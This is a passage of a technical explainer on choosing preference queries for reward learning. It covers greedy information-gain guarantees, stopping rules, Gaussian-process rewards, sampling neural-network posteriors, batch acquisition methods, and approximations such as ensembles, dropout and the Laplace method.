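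However, the last figure is an average over answers the program has not yet received. The classical result behind the guarantee applies to a list of questions fixed in advance, but the program chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. For this case, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) uses a stronger condition, adaptive submodularity, which requires that the expected value of a question never rise, whatever the person answers.

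The car example violates this condition. If the person picks the slower clip twice, the expected information gain from asking the same question again falls from 0.13 bits to 0.07, but if their second answer contradicts the first, it rises to 0.16. Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the guarantee for this reason in their 2020 article, noting that information gain is "only submodular, but not adaptive submodular".

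A different guarantee applies if people never make mistakes. Golovin and colleagues review results showing that choosing questions by information gain then takes, on average, at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where p is the prior probability of the least likely reward. For 1,024 equally likely rewards, this factor is about 8. The bound is loose, since it allows an average of about 80 questions when ten well-chosen ones might be enough, but it does limit how badly the method can do.

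Greedy choice can do very badly when people's answers contain errors. Golovin and colleagues prove this with an abstract example that translates into preference questions. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rewards, and half of all people have misread the instructions and always pick the worse option. One question has an obvious answer, so it reveals whether the person has misread. Ten others each split the rewards in half and together identify the right one, provided the program knows whether to reverse the answers. A good plan therefore takes 11 questions. But if the program scores questions by their information about the reward alone, each of the 11 scores zero, because the obvious question reveals only the misreading and the other ten can't be interpreted without its answer. The program instead asks questions that check one reward at a time in a way the misreading can't affect, and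 it needs more than 500 of them on average.

This example requires all of a person's answers to share an error. Most reward learning instead assumes that errors are independent once the reward is known. Under that assumption, a set of questions never yields more information than the sum of what each question yields alone, so 11 worthless questions cannot form a useful set. A designer who suspects a shared error can make it one of the parameters to learn. Each of the 11 questions then scores 1 bit, and the greedy program finds the short plan. But the program may also use questions to learn details of the error that are irrelevant to the reward.

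Assuming that people's errors are independent rules out the bad example but does not provide a guarantee. Golovin and colleagues designed another criterion, EC², that is adaptively submodular and stays within a factor of 2 ln(1/p) + 1 of the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely combination of a reward and a pattern of errors. If people can err independently on each of N questions, there are 2ᴺ patterns of errors, and the factor is larger than N. No plan takes more than N questions, so the bound is then trivial. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) likewise describes EC² as near-optimal only for tests without noise, and points out that with noise some chance of error remains even after every test.

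The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Golovin and colleagues compared criteria for choosing questions about pairs of lotteries, such as a sure gain against a gamble, to identify which of four economic theories described a simulated person. The simulated person answered according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Information gain did significantly better than random querying, while entropy sampling, which ignores answer noise, and two other popular criteria did significantly worse. A fast approximation of EC² beat information gain when the parameters of each theory were known, but did slightly worse when they were uncertain.

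### When should the program stop?

Each question takes a person's time, and eventually another one isn't worth asking. Bıyık and colleagues assign every question a penalty, measured in bits, and subtract it from the expected information gain. The program stops when the result is negative for every question in the pool. They present a proof that this rule is optimal.

The argument is that a series of further questions yields at most the sum of the information each would yield if the program asked it now, so if no single question is worth asking, no series is either. This is correct for a list fixed in advance, but it fails when the program can decide what to ask after seeing an answer, for the same reason the greedy guarantee does.

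The car example again shows the problem. Suppose the odds are 0.73 to 0.27 in favour of "caution", and the only available question is the familiar one, at a cost of 0.13 bits. Its expected gain is 0.127 bits, so the rule tells the program to stop. Consider instead a plan to ask once and then ask again only if the person picks the faster clip:

| Plan | Expected information (bits) | Expected cost (bits) | Net (bits) |
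|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask once | 0.127 | 0.130 | −0.003 |
| Ask once, and again after a contrary answer | 0.190 | 0.181 | +0.009 |

The third plan is better than stopping, so the rule is not optimal.

The loss here is tiny, but it grows when the program is confident, which is when a stopping rule matters. Suppose one reward has a probability of 0.99 and the person's answers are 95% reliable. The next question is then worth only 0.037 bits. About 6% of the time, though, the answer is a surprise, and a follow-up question is then worth 0.43 bits. If the program plans for that follow-up, the first question is worth asking as long as the effort of answering a question is equivalent to at most 0.059 bits. The rule counts only the next question, so it stops when the effort exceeds 0.037 bits.

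The rule can only err by stopping too early, because when some question is worth its cost, asking it is at least as good as stopping. This half of the proof holds for any program.

Bıyık and colleagues used 100 simulated people to set the cost so that the stopping rule would trigger once alignment had levelled off, then tested the rule on 100 others. On all the tasks, the program stopped close to the point where total information minus cost was highest. However, they set the cost using the true weights, which a designer does not have for real users. The 2020 article keeps the stopping rule and the claim that it is optimal, although it drops the greedy guarantee.

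### A curved reward with a formula for its entropies

Linear rewards cannot express some simple preferences. In the mini-golf task from *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, a Fetch robot varies the speed and angle of its shot, and a person values each of eight targets differently. A reward that is linear in speed and angle always has its maximum at a corner of the permitted range. If the person's favourite target is in the middle, no choice of weights will make the robot aim for it.

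The paper replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, so the reward can be almost any smooth function of the features. The program represents its uncertainty about the rewards of any set of trajectories as a joint Gaussian distribution. Before the person answers any questions, the correlation between the rewards of two trajectories depends on the distance between their features, so that similar shots get similar rewards. The model sets the reward of one reference point to zero by convention.

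The paper also models answers with the cumulative normal distribution, Φ, instead of the Bradley-Terry curve. Φ has nearly the same S shape but is easier to combine with Gaussian uncertainty. The exact posterior is still no longer Gaussian after the first answer, so the paper uses the Laplace approximation, which is fast but lost a good deal of information in the medical test by Houlsby and colleagues.

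With this approximation, the program's belief about a question comes down to two numbers: the mean μ and the variance σ² of the difference between the two rewards. If the unit of reward is chosen so that the answer noise has a standard deviation of 1, then Houlsby and colleagues give the information gain as

$$\text{EIG} \approx h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + C^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2 + C^2)}\right), \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln 2}{2}} \approx 1.04$$

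where h(p) is the entropy of an answer with probability p. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer and is exact for a Gaussian belief. The second is the average answer noise, which has no exact formula. Houlsby and colleagues noticed that the entropy h(Φ(x)), plotted against x, is almost exactly the bell curve exp(−x²/(π ln 2)). The two curves never differ by more than 0.003 bits, and the average of a bell curve over a Gaussian does have a formula.

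Some values show how the formula behaves:

| Mean difference μ | Variance σ² | Answer entropy | Average answer noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The first row is a question with identical options, whose rewards cannot differ. In the second and third rows, the program's estimate favors neither option, and the question is more informative when the difference in reward could be large. In the last row, the estimate already favors one option, so the question is less informative.

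With the formula, the program doesn't need to sample. With a linear reward, one sample of the weights gives the reward of every trajectory in the pool. A sample from a Gaussian process can't be described by a few weights, so without the formula the program would have to draw a separate value for each trajectory.

### Results with Gaussian processes

The paper's simulations tested the method on the car and the tosser, with up to 200 questions and five random true rewards of each type, linear and quadratic in the features. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted the simulated person's answers better than a linear model, whose accuracy varied widely from run to run. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up.

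Unlike the main comparison of 2019, these experiments included random querying, and the reward was learned significantly faster with information gain on both tasks. The result depends partly on the test set. Random actions mostly produce dull trajectories, in which the car barely moves or the tosser misses the object, so the team built a test set of varied trajectories. They warn that if the test set is full of dull trajectories, random querying can look as good as information gain or better, because its questions are mostly about dull trajectories too. A varied test set is sensible for a robot that has to perform well across its full range of behaviour, but whether information gain is faster than random querying depends on which comparisons the designer wants the reward model to get right.

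The mini-golf study had ten participants. Each answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions for testing.

| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random querying | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear reward, information gain | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

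The differences between the first row and the others are significant (p < 0.05). The accuracy figures come from only 50 test answers in total, so the advantage over random querying is six more correct predictions. The ratings are stronger evidence because they concern what the robot did. They also show that a good acquisition function cannot make up for a reward model with the wrong functional form, because well-chosen questions with a linear reward led to worse shots than random questions with a Gaussian process.

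The extra flexibility makes the computation in each round grow faster as answers accumulate. With a linear reward, each new answer adds a factor to the posterior, so the work per evaluation grows in proportion to the number of answers. A Gaussian process uses a matrix with a row and a column for every trajectory the person has seen, two for each question. Standard methods for such matrices take time proportional to the cube of their size, so doubling the number of answers multiplies the work by about eight. This is manageable after 15 answers (a 30 by 30 matrix) or 200 (400 by 400), but with 100,000 answers the matrix would have 40 billion entries.

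For a robot with one owner, the number of features is the tighter limit. The mini-golf reward has two features and the simulated car's has four, and the paper says the method becomes computationally heavy when there are many. Each answer is also informative mainly about trajectories with similar features, and with more features, fewer trajectories are similar to any the person has judged. Designers therefore still have to choose a short list of features by hand. The paper calls it unrealistic to expect the method to work on raw trajectories, which are long records of states and actions.

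## Why is it hard to sample the posterior of a neural reward model?

A neural network learns its own features from raw states, so the designer no longer has to choose a short list by hand. But the network has so many parameters that drawing samples from its posterior is hard, and the program has to draw them again after every answer. Once it has the samples, averaging over them to calculate expected information gain is as easy for a network as for a reward with four weights.

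### How many samples does the average need?

Each posterior sample affects a question's score only through the probability it gives to the answer "A". The error of the average therefore depends on the number of samples, M, and on how much these probabilities vary, but not directly on the number of weights in the model.

Part of this error is a bias. The estimate of the answer noise is right on average, but the estimate of the total uncertainty is too low. The program computes that second estimate as the entropy of an average prediction, and the average contains some chance error. Because the entropy curve is concave, errors in the two directions do not cancel. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, prove that any strictly concave function makes such an estimate too low. Expanding the entropy h around the true mean prediction p gives the size of the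 bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(\hat p)] \;\approx\; h(p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h''(p)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \;=\; h(p) - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_m)}{2M\,p(1-p)\ln 2}$$

Here p̂ is the average over M samples, and p_m is the prediction of one sample. In the "clear split" query from the earlier example, half of the posterior gives "A" a probability of 0.95 and the other half gives it 0.05. The variance is 0.2025, the mean is 0.5, and the bias is 0.58/M. The true score of 0.71 bits therefore comes out about 0.12 bits too low with five samples and 0.006 bits too low with 100. (The exact figure for five samples is 0.13.)

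A number between 0 and 1 with mean p has a variance of at most p(1 − p), so the bias is never much more than 0.72/M bits, for any question and any reward model. The formula for the bias is the variance approximation to the information gain, divided by M. Using five samples therefore lowers every score by roughly a fifth, which leaves the ranking of the questions almost unchanged.

Expected information gain is also easier to estimate for preference queries than for continuous measurements. Rainforth and colleagues show that when an experiment has finitely many outcomes, the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples. Dividing this error by 100 takes about 100 times as many samples for a preference query and about 1,000 times as many for a continuous measurement. If the program simulates more outcomes of a continuous measurement without drawing more samples for each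 one, the estimate converges to a wrong value. Neither rate depends on the number of parameters.

Zhou and Biyik varied the number of samples, M, from 5 to 150 with a small network and measured the average log-probability that the trained model gave to new answers. It was −0.22 with both 5 and 150 samples, and slightly worse in between. They ran each setting only three times, but the results show no sign that using too few samples limited the method's performance.

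### Picking the highest score from a large pool

The program uses the scores only to find the best question, which Zhou and Biyik choose from a pool of 150,000. Choosing the highest score in a large pool favours questions whose scores are too high by chance. This problem comes from errors that differ from question to question, not from a bias that lowers every score by the same proportion.

Suppose the pool contains 1,000 clear splits and 100,000 lopsided questions. On a lopsided question, 90% of the posterior gives "A" a probability of 0.95 and the other 10% gives it 0.05. Its true information gain is 0.30 bits, less than half that of a clear split. With five samples, either kind of question can score at most 0.69 bits, which happens when the samples divide three to two. On average, 62.5% of the clear splits and 8.1% of the lopsided questions get this score. That leaves 625 clear splits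 and 8,100 lopsided questions tied for first place, so a program that breaks ties at random will usually ask a lopsided one.

With 100 samples this problem practically never occurs, because a lopsided question could compete only if about 40 of the samples came from the minority, and the expected number is ten. So M = 5 is risky with a large pool, even though its average error is moderate. Five is still a common choice when each sample is a separately trained network, because every extra sample means training another one.

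All of this assumes that the samples come from the true posterior. Ao and Li (2023), in *On Estimating the Gradient of the Expected Information Gain*, separate two kinds of error in a method for designing experiments. Their estimator is unbiased if the samples are perfect. But a Markov chain that stops after finitely many steps gives imperfect samples, and drawing more samples from the wrong distribution does not correct the error.

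### How many numbers describe the posterior?

The simplest description of a posterior over several parameters is a Gaussian, which needs a mean for each parameter and a covariance for each pair to describe how the two vary together. For example, if the answers fix only the sum of two weights, one weight can be high only if the other is low. A program that ignores their covariance will draw pairs of weights that contradict the answers.

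The small networks in Zhou and Biyik's main experiments have two hidden layers of 64 units. If 17 numbers describe the robot's state, the first layer has 17 × 64 weights and 64 offsets, or 1,152 parameters. The second has 64 × 64 weights and 64 offsets, or 4,160 parameters, and the output layer has 65, for a total of 5,377.

| Reward model | Parameters | Covariance entries | Storage at 4 bytes each |
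|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, four features | 4 | 16 | 64 bytes |
| Two layers of 64 units | 5,377 | 29 million | 116 megabytes |
| Largest network in their scaling tests | 2 million | 4 trillion | 16 terabytes |

The covariance matrix is symmetric, so a program needs to store only about half of its entries, but that number still grows with the square of the parameter count. Zhou and Biyik give this growth as the reason they do not work with all the parameters at once.

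The table overstates the problem when there are few answers. Each answer depends on the parameters through one number, the difference between two returns. Near any setting of the parameters, 68 answers can therefore narrow the posterior in at most 68 directions and leave it as wide as the prior in all the others. Storing those 68 directions instead of the full matrix takes about 370,000 numbers for the small network and 136 million for the large one. This shortcut becomes less useful as answers accumulate, and it works only if a Gaussian around one setting describes the posterior well.

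For a linear reward with Bradley-Terry answers, the posterior has a single peak, so a Gaussian is often a reasonable approximation. For a neural network, the return is a complicated function of the parameters, so the posterior can have curved ridges and many peaks. The alternative is to draw samples without assuming a shape for the posterior, as the Metropolis algorithm does for linear rewards.

### Why a random walk slows down

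A random walk would be slower in more dimensions even if the posterior were as simple as a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d directions. The squared distance of a sample from the peak would be a sum of d terms that each average 1, so a typical sample would lie about √d from the peak.

From there, a random step is nearly always at right angles to the direction of the peak, because only one of the d directions leads there. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of length L adds about L² to the squared distance from the peak, which typically multiplies the posterior density by e^(−L²/2). The walk accepts about 23% of proposals of length 2.4, but fewer than one in a million of length 10.

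The useful step length therefore stays near 2.4 in any number of dimensions, while the distance the walk has to cover grows with √d. In four dimensions that distance is 2, so a single accepted step can cross the posterior, but in 5,377 dimensions it is 73. Because a random walk often doubles back, it needs roughly 4,000 proposals in 5,377 dimensions to produce one sample that is independent of the last, and about 1.5 million proposals with 2 million parameters. Each proposal requires running the network on every clip the person has judged.

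The answers narrow a real posterior in some directions and leave it wide in others, which makes the walk even slower. The steps have to be short enough for the narrowest direction, but the walk has to cross the widest. If the widest direction is 100 times wider than the narrowest, the walk may need up to 10,000 times as many steps as it would if the posterior were round.

### What careful sampling costs

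Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reduces the doubling back. It treats the current parameters as the position of a particle, gives it a random push, and simulates its path over a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior probability. The slope of the landscape steers the particle, so it can travel a long way and still arrive at a plausible setting. The program simulates the path in small steps and calculates the slope from the whole dataset at every step. It then accepts or rejects the new setting to correct for errors in the simulation.

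In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used this method to get the best samples they could, however much computation it took. They ran it on 512 of Google's TPU processors, using networks that classify small photographs and film reviews. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and some runs used 100,000 steps for one path.

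Izmailov and colleagues could not save much computation by taking longer steps. With a step size of 0.00001, the average probability of accepting the end of a path was 72.2%. A step size 50 times larger reduced it to 12.5% and made the network's predictions clearly worse. Shorter paths did not help either, because they made successive samples more alike. They present the method as a tool for studying posteriors and do not recommend it for practical use.

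A reward model needs less computation than these classifiers because it learns from less data. After 68 answers about pairs of clips with 50 states each, calculating the slope involves 6,800 states and takes about 200 million arithmetic operations for the network with 5,377 parameters. If each sample required 100,000 steps, as in the longest of these runs, one sample would take a few seconds on a fast graphics processor, and 100 samples would take several minutes. With 2 million parameters, 100 samples would take about a day.

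These estimates are rough, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a particular posterior needs. But they suggest that the obstacle for a small reward model is waiting time, since a person who answers in three to five seconds will not wait several minutes for each question. For a large network, even an overnight run would produce too few samples.

### Which peaks matter?

The posterior of a neural network has an enormous number of peaks, but most of them are copies. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. Two layers of 64 units allow 64! × 64! orderings, or about 10¹⁷⁸. As long as the prior treats all units alike, every copy has the same posterior probability.

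These copies do not change the score of any question, because the formula uses only the predicted probabilities of the answers, which are the same for every copy. A program that draws all its samples near one copy therefore gets the same scores as a program that visits them all. Not knowing the order of the hidden units adds about 592 bits to the parameter entropy. No answer can reveal the order, so those bits cancel when the entropy after an answer is subtracted from the entropy before it, as do the bits added by a change in units of measurement.

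The copies are a problem only for methods that average the weights or fit one Gaussian across several copies. For example, a network might have two hidden units that each output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 and the second's are both −1, the network returns its input unchanged, and so does the copy with the two units swapped. But averaging the two copies' weights makes every weight zero, so the resulting network returns zero for every input. Averaging the copies' predictions avoids the problem.

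Other peaks represent different explanations of the same answers, and missing one of them does change the scores. Suppose that in every pair of clips the person has compared, the slower car also kept further away from other cars. The person may care about speed or about distance, and a network can fit the answers either way. Comparing a fast car on an empty road with a slow car close behind another would separate the two explanations. If both are equally likely and predict opposite answers with probability 0.95, this question is worth 0.71 bits. But if all the samples come from the peak for speed, they make the same prediction and the question scores zero. The program then never asks it and remains confident about a reward that may be wrong.

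A program that visits both peaks can still score a question wrongly if it gives the peaks the wrong probabilities. Suppose speed has a posterior probability of 0.9 and distance 0.1, and the program runs two chains, each of which stays in the peak where it starts. If one chain starts in each peak, each explanation gets half the samples. The program then scores the question at 0.71 bits instead of the correct 0.30.

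The results of Izmailov and colleagues are fairly reassuring on this point. They compared several chains from different starting points using R-hat, a standard statistic that is close to 1 when each chain covers the same range as all of them together. R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on the photographs and 98% on the film reviews. For the same amount of computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. R-hat was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were in different parts of the parameter space even though their predictions were similar. The agreement in predictions matters more, because a question's score depends only on predictions.

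However, R-hat cannot detect a peak that none of the chains found. The networks were also classifiers rather than reward models. The long paths that let the chains move between regions also made them slow, so a faster method may get stuck where these chains did not. Methods that fit one Gaussian around a trained network, such as the Laplace approximation, cover a single peak by design.

A posterior with several peaks is a different problem from annotators with different tastes. Zhou and Biyik discuss the two together and suggest that methods for posteriors with many peaks may help when annotators disagree. But if a program fits one reward to everyone's answers, the posterior need not have a peak for each group of annotators. With a linear reward, the posterior has only one peak, whoever gave the answers. As answers accumulate, it concentrates on the compromise that best predicts how often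 people choose each option. To represent the groups, the program needs a model with several rewards.

### Every answer makes the samples out of date

Each new answer changes the posterior, so the old samples no longer describe it. With four weights, the program runs the random walk again, which takes a fraction of a second. With a neural network, updating the samples requires a method that takes less computation than rerunning the walk.

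One option is to keep the old samples and weight each by the probability it gave to the person's answer. This is Bayes' rule applied to the samples, and it takes almost no computation. However, the samples disagree on a good question, so each answer leaves a large share of them with little weight. After one answer that clearly splits the samples, 100 weighted samples are only as useful as about 55 equally weighted ones. After five such answers, each splitting the samples in a new way, they are as useful as about five.

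The program could also start again from the prior, drawing random networks and keeping each one with a probability equal to its likelihood for all the answers so far. The kept networks would be exact, independent posterior samples, and the number of draws would not depend on the number of parameters. But every answer that the program could not predict halves the share of networks it keeps. After ten such answers, it keeps one in 1,024, and after 30, about one in a billion. The method is practical only for the first few questions, and a better acquisition function makes it fail sooner because it chooses questions whose answers are less predictable.

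A third approach is to continue a Markov chain from its last position after each new answer. An answer carries at most one bit on average, so the posterior usually changes little and a short run may be enough. Zhou and Biyik include such a method among their baselines, but they sample only the network's last layer. According to their appendix, they run 20 warm-up steps and 500 further steps after each answer, but their main text says that convergence takes more than a thousand steps.

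Many programs instead retrain the network on all the answers, because training on only the latest one can make its predictions worse for earlier ones. With eight initial answers and 60 queries, one training pass after each query means processing 2,310 answers, compared with 60 if the program could train on each new answer only once. The difference grows with the square of the number of queries. Training several networks separately multiplies the work by the number of networks, and each training run takes many passes.

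Retraining after each answer also brings little benefit. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) points out that a single new example is likely to have very little effect on most modern models. This is a strong reason to ask several questions before updating the posterior. With batches of ten, 60 queries need six updates instead of 60.

### Scoring a batch of questions

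The simplest way to fill a batch is to take the ten questions with the highest individual scores, but these are often near-duplicates. In the example with four rewards, two clear splits that divide the rewards differently are worth 1.43 bits together, while asking the same one twice gives only 0.88 bits. Adding up the individual scores gives 1.43 bits for both batches.

*BatchBALD* (2019), by Andreas Kirsch and colleagues, solves this problem by scoring the batch as a whole. It uses the mutual information between all the answers in the batch and the parameters:

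$$\text{EIG}(Q_1,\dots,Q_B) = H(y_1,\dots,y_B) - \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y_b \mid Q_b,\theta)\big]$$

The second term is a simple sum because the answers are independent once the reward is known. The first term is the entropy of the whole combination of answers. The program estimates the probability of each combination from the posterior samples:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_B) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\prod_{b=1}^{B} P(y_b \mid Q_b, \theta_m)$$

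If two questions are near-duplicates, their answers tend to agree, so the combination is more predictable and the batch gets a lower score.

A pool of 499,500 questions contains about 10⁵⁰ possible batches of ten, far too many to check, so *BatchBALD* starts with the best single question and repeatedly adds the one that raises the joint score most. Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *PowerEvaluationBALD*, note that this greedy method gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best batch. The guarantee applies here because the program chooses the whole batch before it sees any answers.

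In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, *BatchBALD* chose more varied batches than individual scoring did and needed fewer labels and fewer rounds of retraining. However, choosing each batch takes more computation. A batch of B questions has 2^B possible combinations of answers, or 1,024 for ten questions and about a million for 20. With 100 samples and 499,500 candidates, choosing just the tenth question takes about 50 billion multiplications if the program lists every combination.

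### A limit of log₂ M bits

The number of samples also limits the score, and more computing power does not remove this limit. The formula treats the M samples as M equally likely rewards. Their entropy is log₂ M bits, and no set of answers can remove more uncertainty than that. A batch can therefore score at most 2.3 bits with five samples and 6.6 bits with 100, even if its answers would provide far more information under the true posterior.

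Ten clear splits that each test something different are worth 7.1 bits, which is more than the limit for 100 samples. As the estimated score approaches the limit, every remaining candidate seems to add almost nothing, and the program's choice among them depends on chance variation in the samples. Measuring the full value of the ten questions takes at least 140 samples, and for 20 such questions it takes at least about 20,000. A good estimate needs more samples than these minimums.

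Kirsch and Gal report the same behaviour in practice, with *BatchBALD* already struggling at batches of ten. They say that approximations to the joint entropy quickly get worse, so the later choices are essentially random. Ao and Li found a similar weakness in a method that reuses one finite set of parameter samples to estimate how the information gain changes with the design. The method worked well when the true gain was small but badly when it was large.

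The limit affects only batches of several questions, because a single preference query is worth at most 1 bit, and two samples are enough for the estimate to reach that. Reweighted samples run out for a related reason. Each informative answer rules out some of the M rewards, and after log₂ M bits only one is left, whether the answers arrive one at a time or all together.

*Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents Large BatchBALD, an approximation to the joint score meant to require less computation. The paper reports shorter computation times in tests on images and text, especially for large batches.

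### Choosing varied questions without the joint score

Kirsch and Gal propose adding randomness, which takes much less computation. The program raises each question's usual score to a power of about 5 and draws the batch with probabilities proportional to the results. A question that scores 0.71 bits is then about 100 times as likely to enter the batch as one that scores 0.28 bits, but a group of near-duplicates no longer fills the whole batch. With a power of 0, the method becomes random querying.

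They tested it on a set of handwritten digits that contained each image twice with slight variations. It did better than *BatchBALD* and took far less computation. They call these experiments initial, and a mistake in the setup made the training set larger than intended. They also observe that choosing a batch by individual scores works better with fewer samples. Using fewer samples adds noise to the scores, which is harmful when choosing one question but can help when choosing a batch by making it more varied.

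Another approach is to measure directly how different the questions are. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) presents several such methods for linear rewards. The program first selects the 200 best of 500,000 candidate questions, using a score related to volume removal, then reduces these to a batch of ten. One method sorts the 200 into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each. Another, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the one with the lower score.

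None of these methods needs the joint probabilities of the answers, so they avoid both the 2^B combinations and the limit of log₂ M bits. However, their theoretical support is weak. Bıyık and Sadigh's guarantee for successive elimination assumes that only the best of the ten questions in each batch contributes anything, so it allows the program to use ten times as many questions as it would when asking them one at a time.

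Bıyık, Anari and colleagues combine quality and variety in a single formula. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets that favours sets with dissimilar members. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing two questions with scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s is proportional to

$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1 - s^2)$$

Identical questions have a similarity of 1, so they never appear together. If the scores are information gains, two clear splits with a similarity of 0.9 are only slightly more likely to form a batch than a clear split and an unrelated blurred split. The most probable batch is hard to find exactly. Under the best guarantee for the search method, the batch it finds can be less probable by a factor of up to e^B, where B is the number of questions, or about 22,000 for ten questions. In practice it did much better. On four robotics tasks with preference queries,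 it significantly outperformed the four 2018 methods in every comparison but one, where the difference was not significant.

These methods all depend on a good measure of similarity. With a linear reward, the program can compare the feature differences ψ of two questions, because those numbers determine the answers. A neural reward model has no fixed list of features, so the program must compare something else. It can compare raw states, but two clips may look very different and still test the same thing about the reward. It can compare activations in an inner layer of the network, but these change every time the network learns. The most relevant measure is whether predictions for the two questions rise and fall together across posterior samples, but computing it again requires good samples from the posterior.

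## How can samples from a neural reward model be approximated?

Programs that must choose a question within seconds limit what can vary between samples of a neural network instead of sampling its whole posterior. For example, they can train a handful of networks, switch off random units, fit a Gaussian around one trained solution, or keep only part of the network uncertain. Zhou and Biyik built five methods of this kind around the same small network with 5,377 parameters, which learns from eight initial answers and 60 queries.

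### Training several networks

An ensemble is a set of networks that the program trains separately on the same answers and treats as posterior samples. Zhou and Biyik train five, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. After every new answer, the program retrains all five on all the answers so far.

The ensemble members differ because a few dozen answers leave most directions in the parameter space unconstrained. Training hardly changes the weights in those directions, so each network keeps much of its random initialization. Different initial weights can also lead to different peaks of the posterior. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) found that different random initializations were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions.

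But this diversity may not match the posterior. Take a model with one weight, a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and one measurement y of the weight with noise of variance 1. The exact posterior has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. If each member minimises its squared error plus the usual penalty for large weights, every member ends at y/2 wherever it started, and the ensemble has no spread. The same happens to an ensemble of linear output layers on shared, fixed features, because the penalised loss has only one minimum. All the members then make the same predictions, so every question scores zero.

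*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for the reward models of language models, uses a different penalty that pulls each member towards its own random starting weights. In the one-weight example, a member that starts at θ₀ then ends at (y + θ₀)/2. If the program draws the starting weights from the prior, the members have a variance of 1/4, half the correct value. Adding separate random noise of variance 1 to each member's copy of y supplies the other 1/4. A program can't add numerical noise to preference answers, but some teams get a similar effect by training each member on a random resample of the answers. With a neural network, neither technique guarantees the right spread.

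*RewardUQ* adds a second penalty that keeps predicted rewards centred on zero. Comparisons don't determine the zero point, so members' rewards for the same text can drift apart by constants even when their predictions match on every comparison. These constants don't affect information gain, because it uses each member's predicted difference between two options, where they cancel.

Training several complete copies of a large language model takes too much computation. Some teams instead train an ensemble of small networks on the output of one shared pretrained model. If the networks share fixed features, their predictions can differ only in how they use those features. Other teams give each ensemble member its own LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that modify the shared model's layers.

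Unlike a single Gaussian, an ensemble can cover several peaks of the posterior, but the number of members at each peak depends on how easily training reaches it, not on the peak's probability.

### Switching off random units

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed to keep doing this when the trained network makes predictions. Each random selection of units, or mask, produces a slightly different network, and the program treats these networks as posterior samples. Zhou and Biyik switch off each unit with probability 0.3, while Shin and colleagues apply dropout only to the last layer.

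The program trains one network and can then draw any number of dropout masks. Each sample should be one complete reward function, so the program has to apply the same mask to both options in a question. If it draws a new mask for each option, even two identical clips get different returns, and a question comparing them can have an estimated information gain above zero.

Zhou and Biyik cite two critiques of using dropout to approximate posteriors. Jiri Hron and colleagues object to its mathematical justification, which treats training with dropout as finding the distribution with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true posterior. A trained network has finitely many dropout masks, so dropout can produce only finitely many weight settings. A continuous posterior gives any finite set of weight settings a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite and cannot be meaningfully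 minimised.

Ian Osband objects that the spread of dropout samples need not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose a network has learned that one clip's return is 1 higher than another's, and the whole difference passes through one hidden unit. With probability 0.3, the mask removes the unit, and the network gives each answer probability 0.5. Otherwise the program divides the unit's output by 0.7 to keep its average unchanged, which raises the difference to 1.43 and the predicted probability that the better clip is preferred to 0.81. The information gain estimated from these samples is 0.07 bits. If the trained weight is the same after 10,000 answers as after ten, the estimate is also the same, although the program has almost nothing left to learn about the difference.

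Spreading the difference evenly over 64 units reduces its standard deviation from 0.65 to 0.08. But the standard deviation depends on the dropout rate and the weights. More answers affect it only by changing the weights, and those changes may not reduce it. A program that uses dropout may therefore wrongly count variation from its random masks as model uncertainty.

### A Gaussian at the trained solution

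The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from it. Let L(θ) be the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. The slope of L is zero at θ̂, so to second order

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^{\top} H\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

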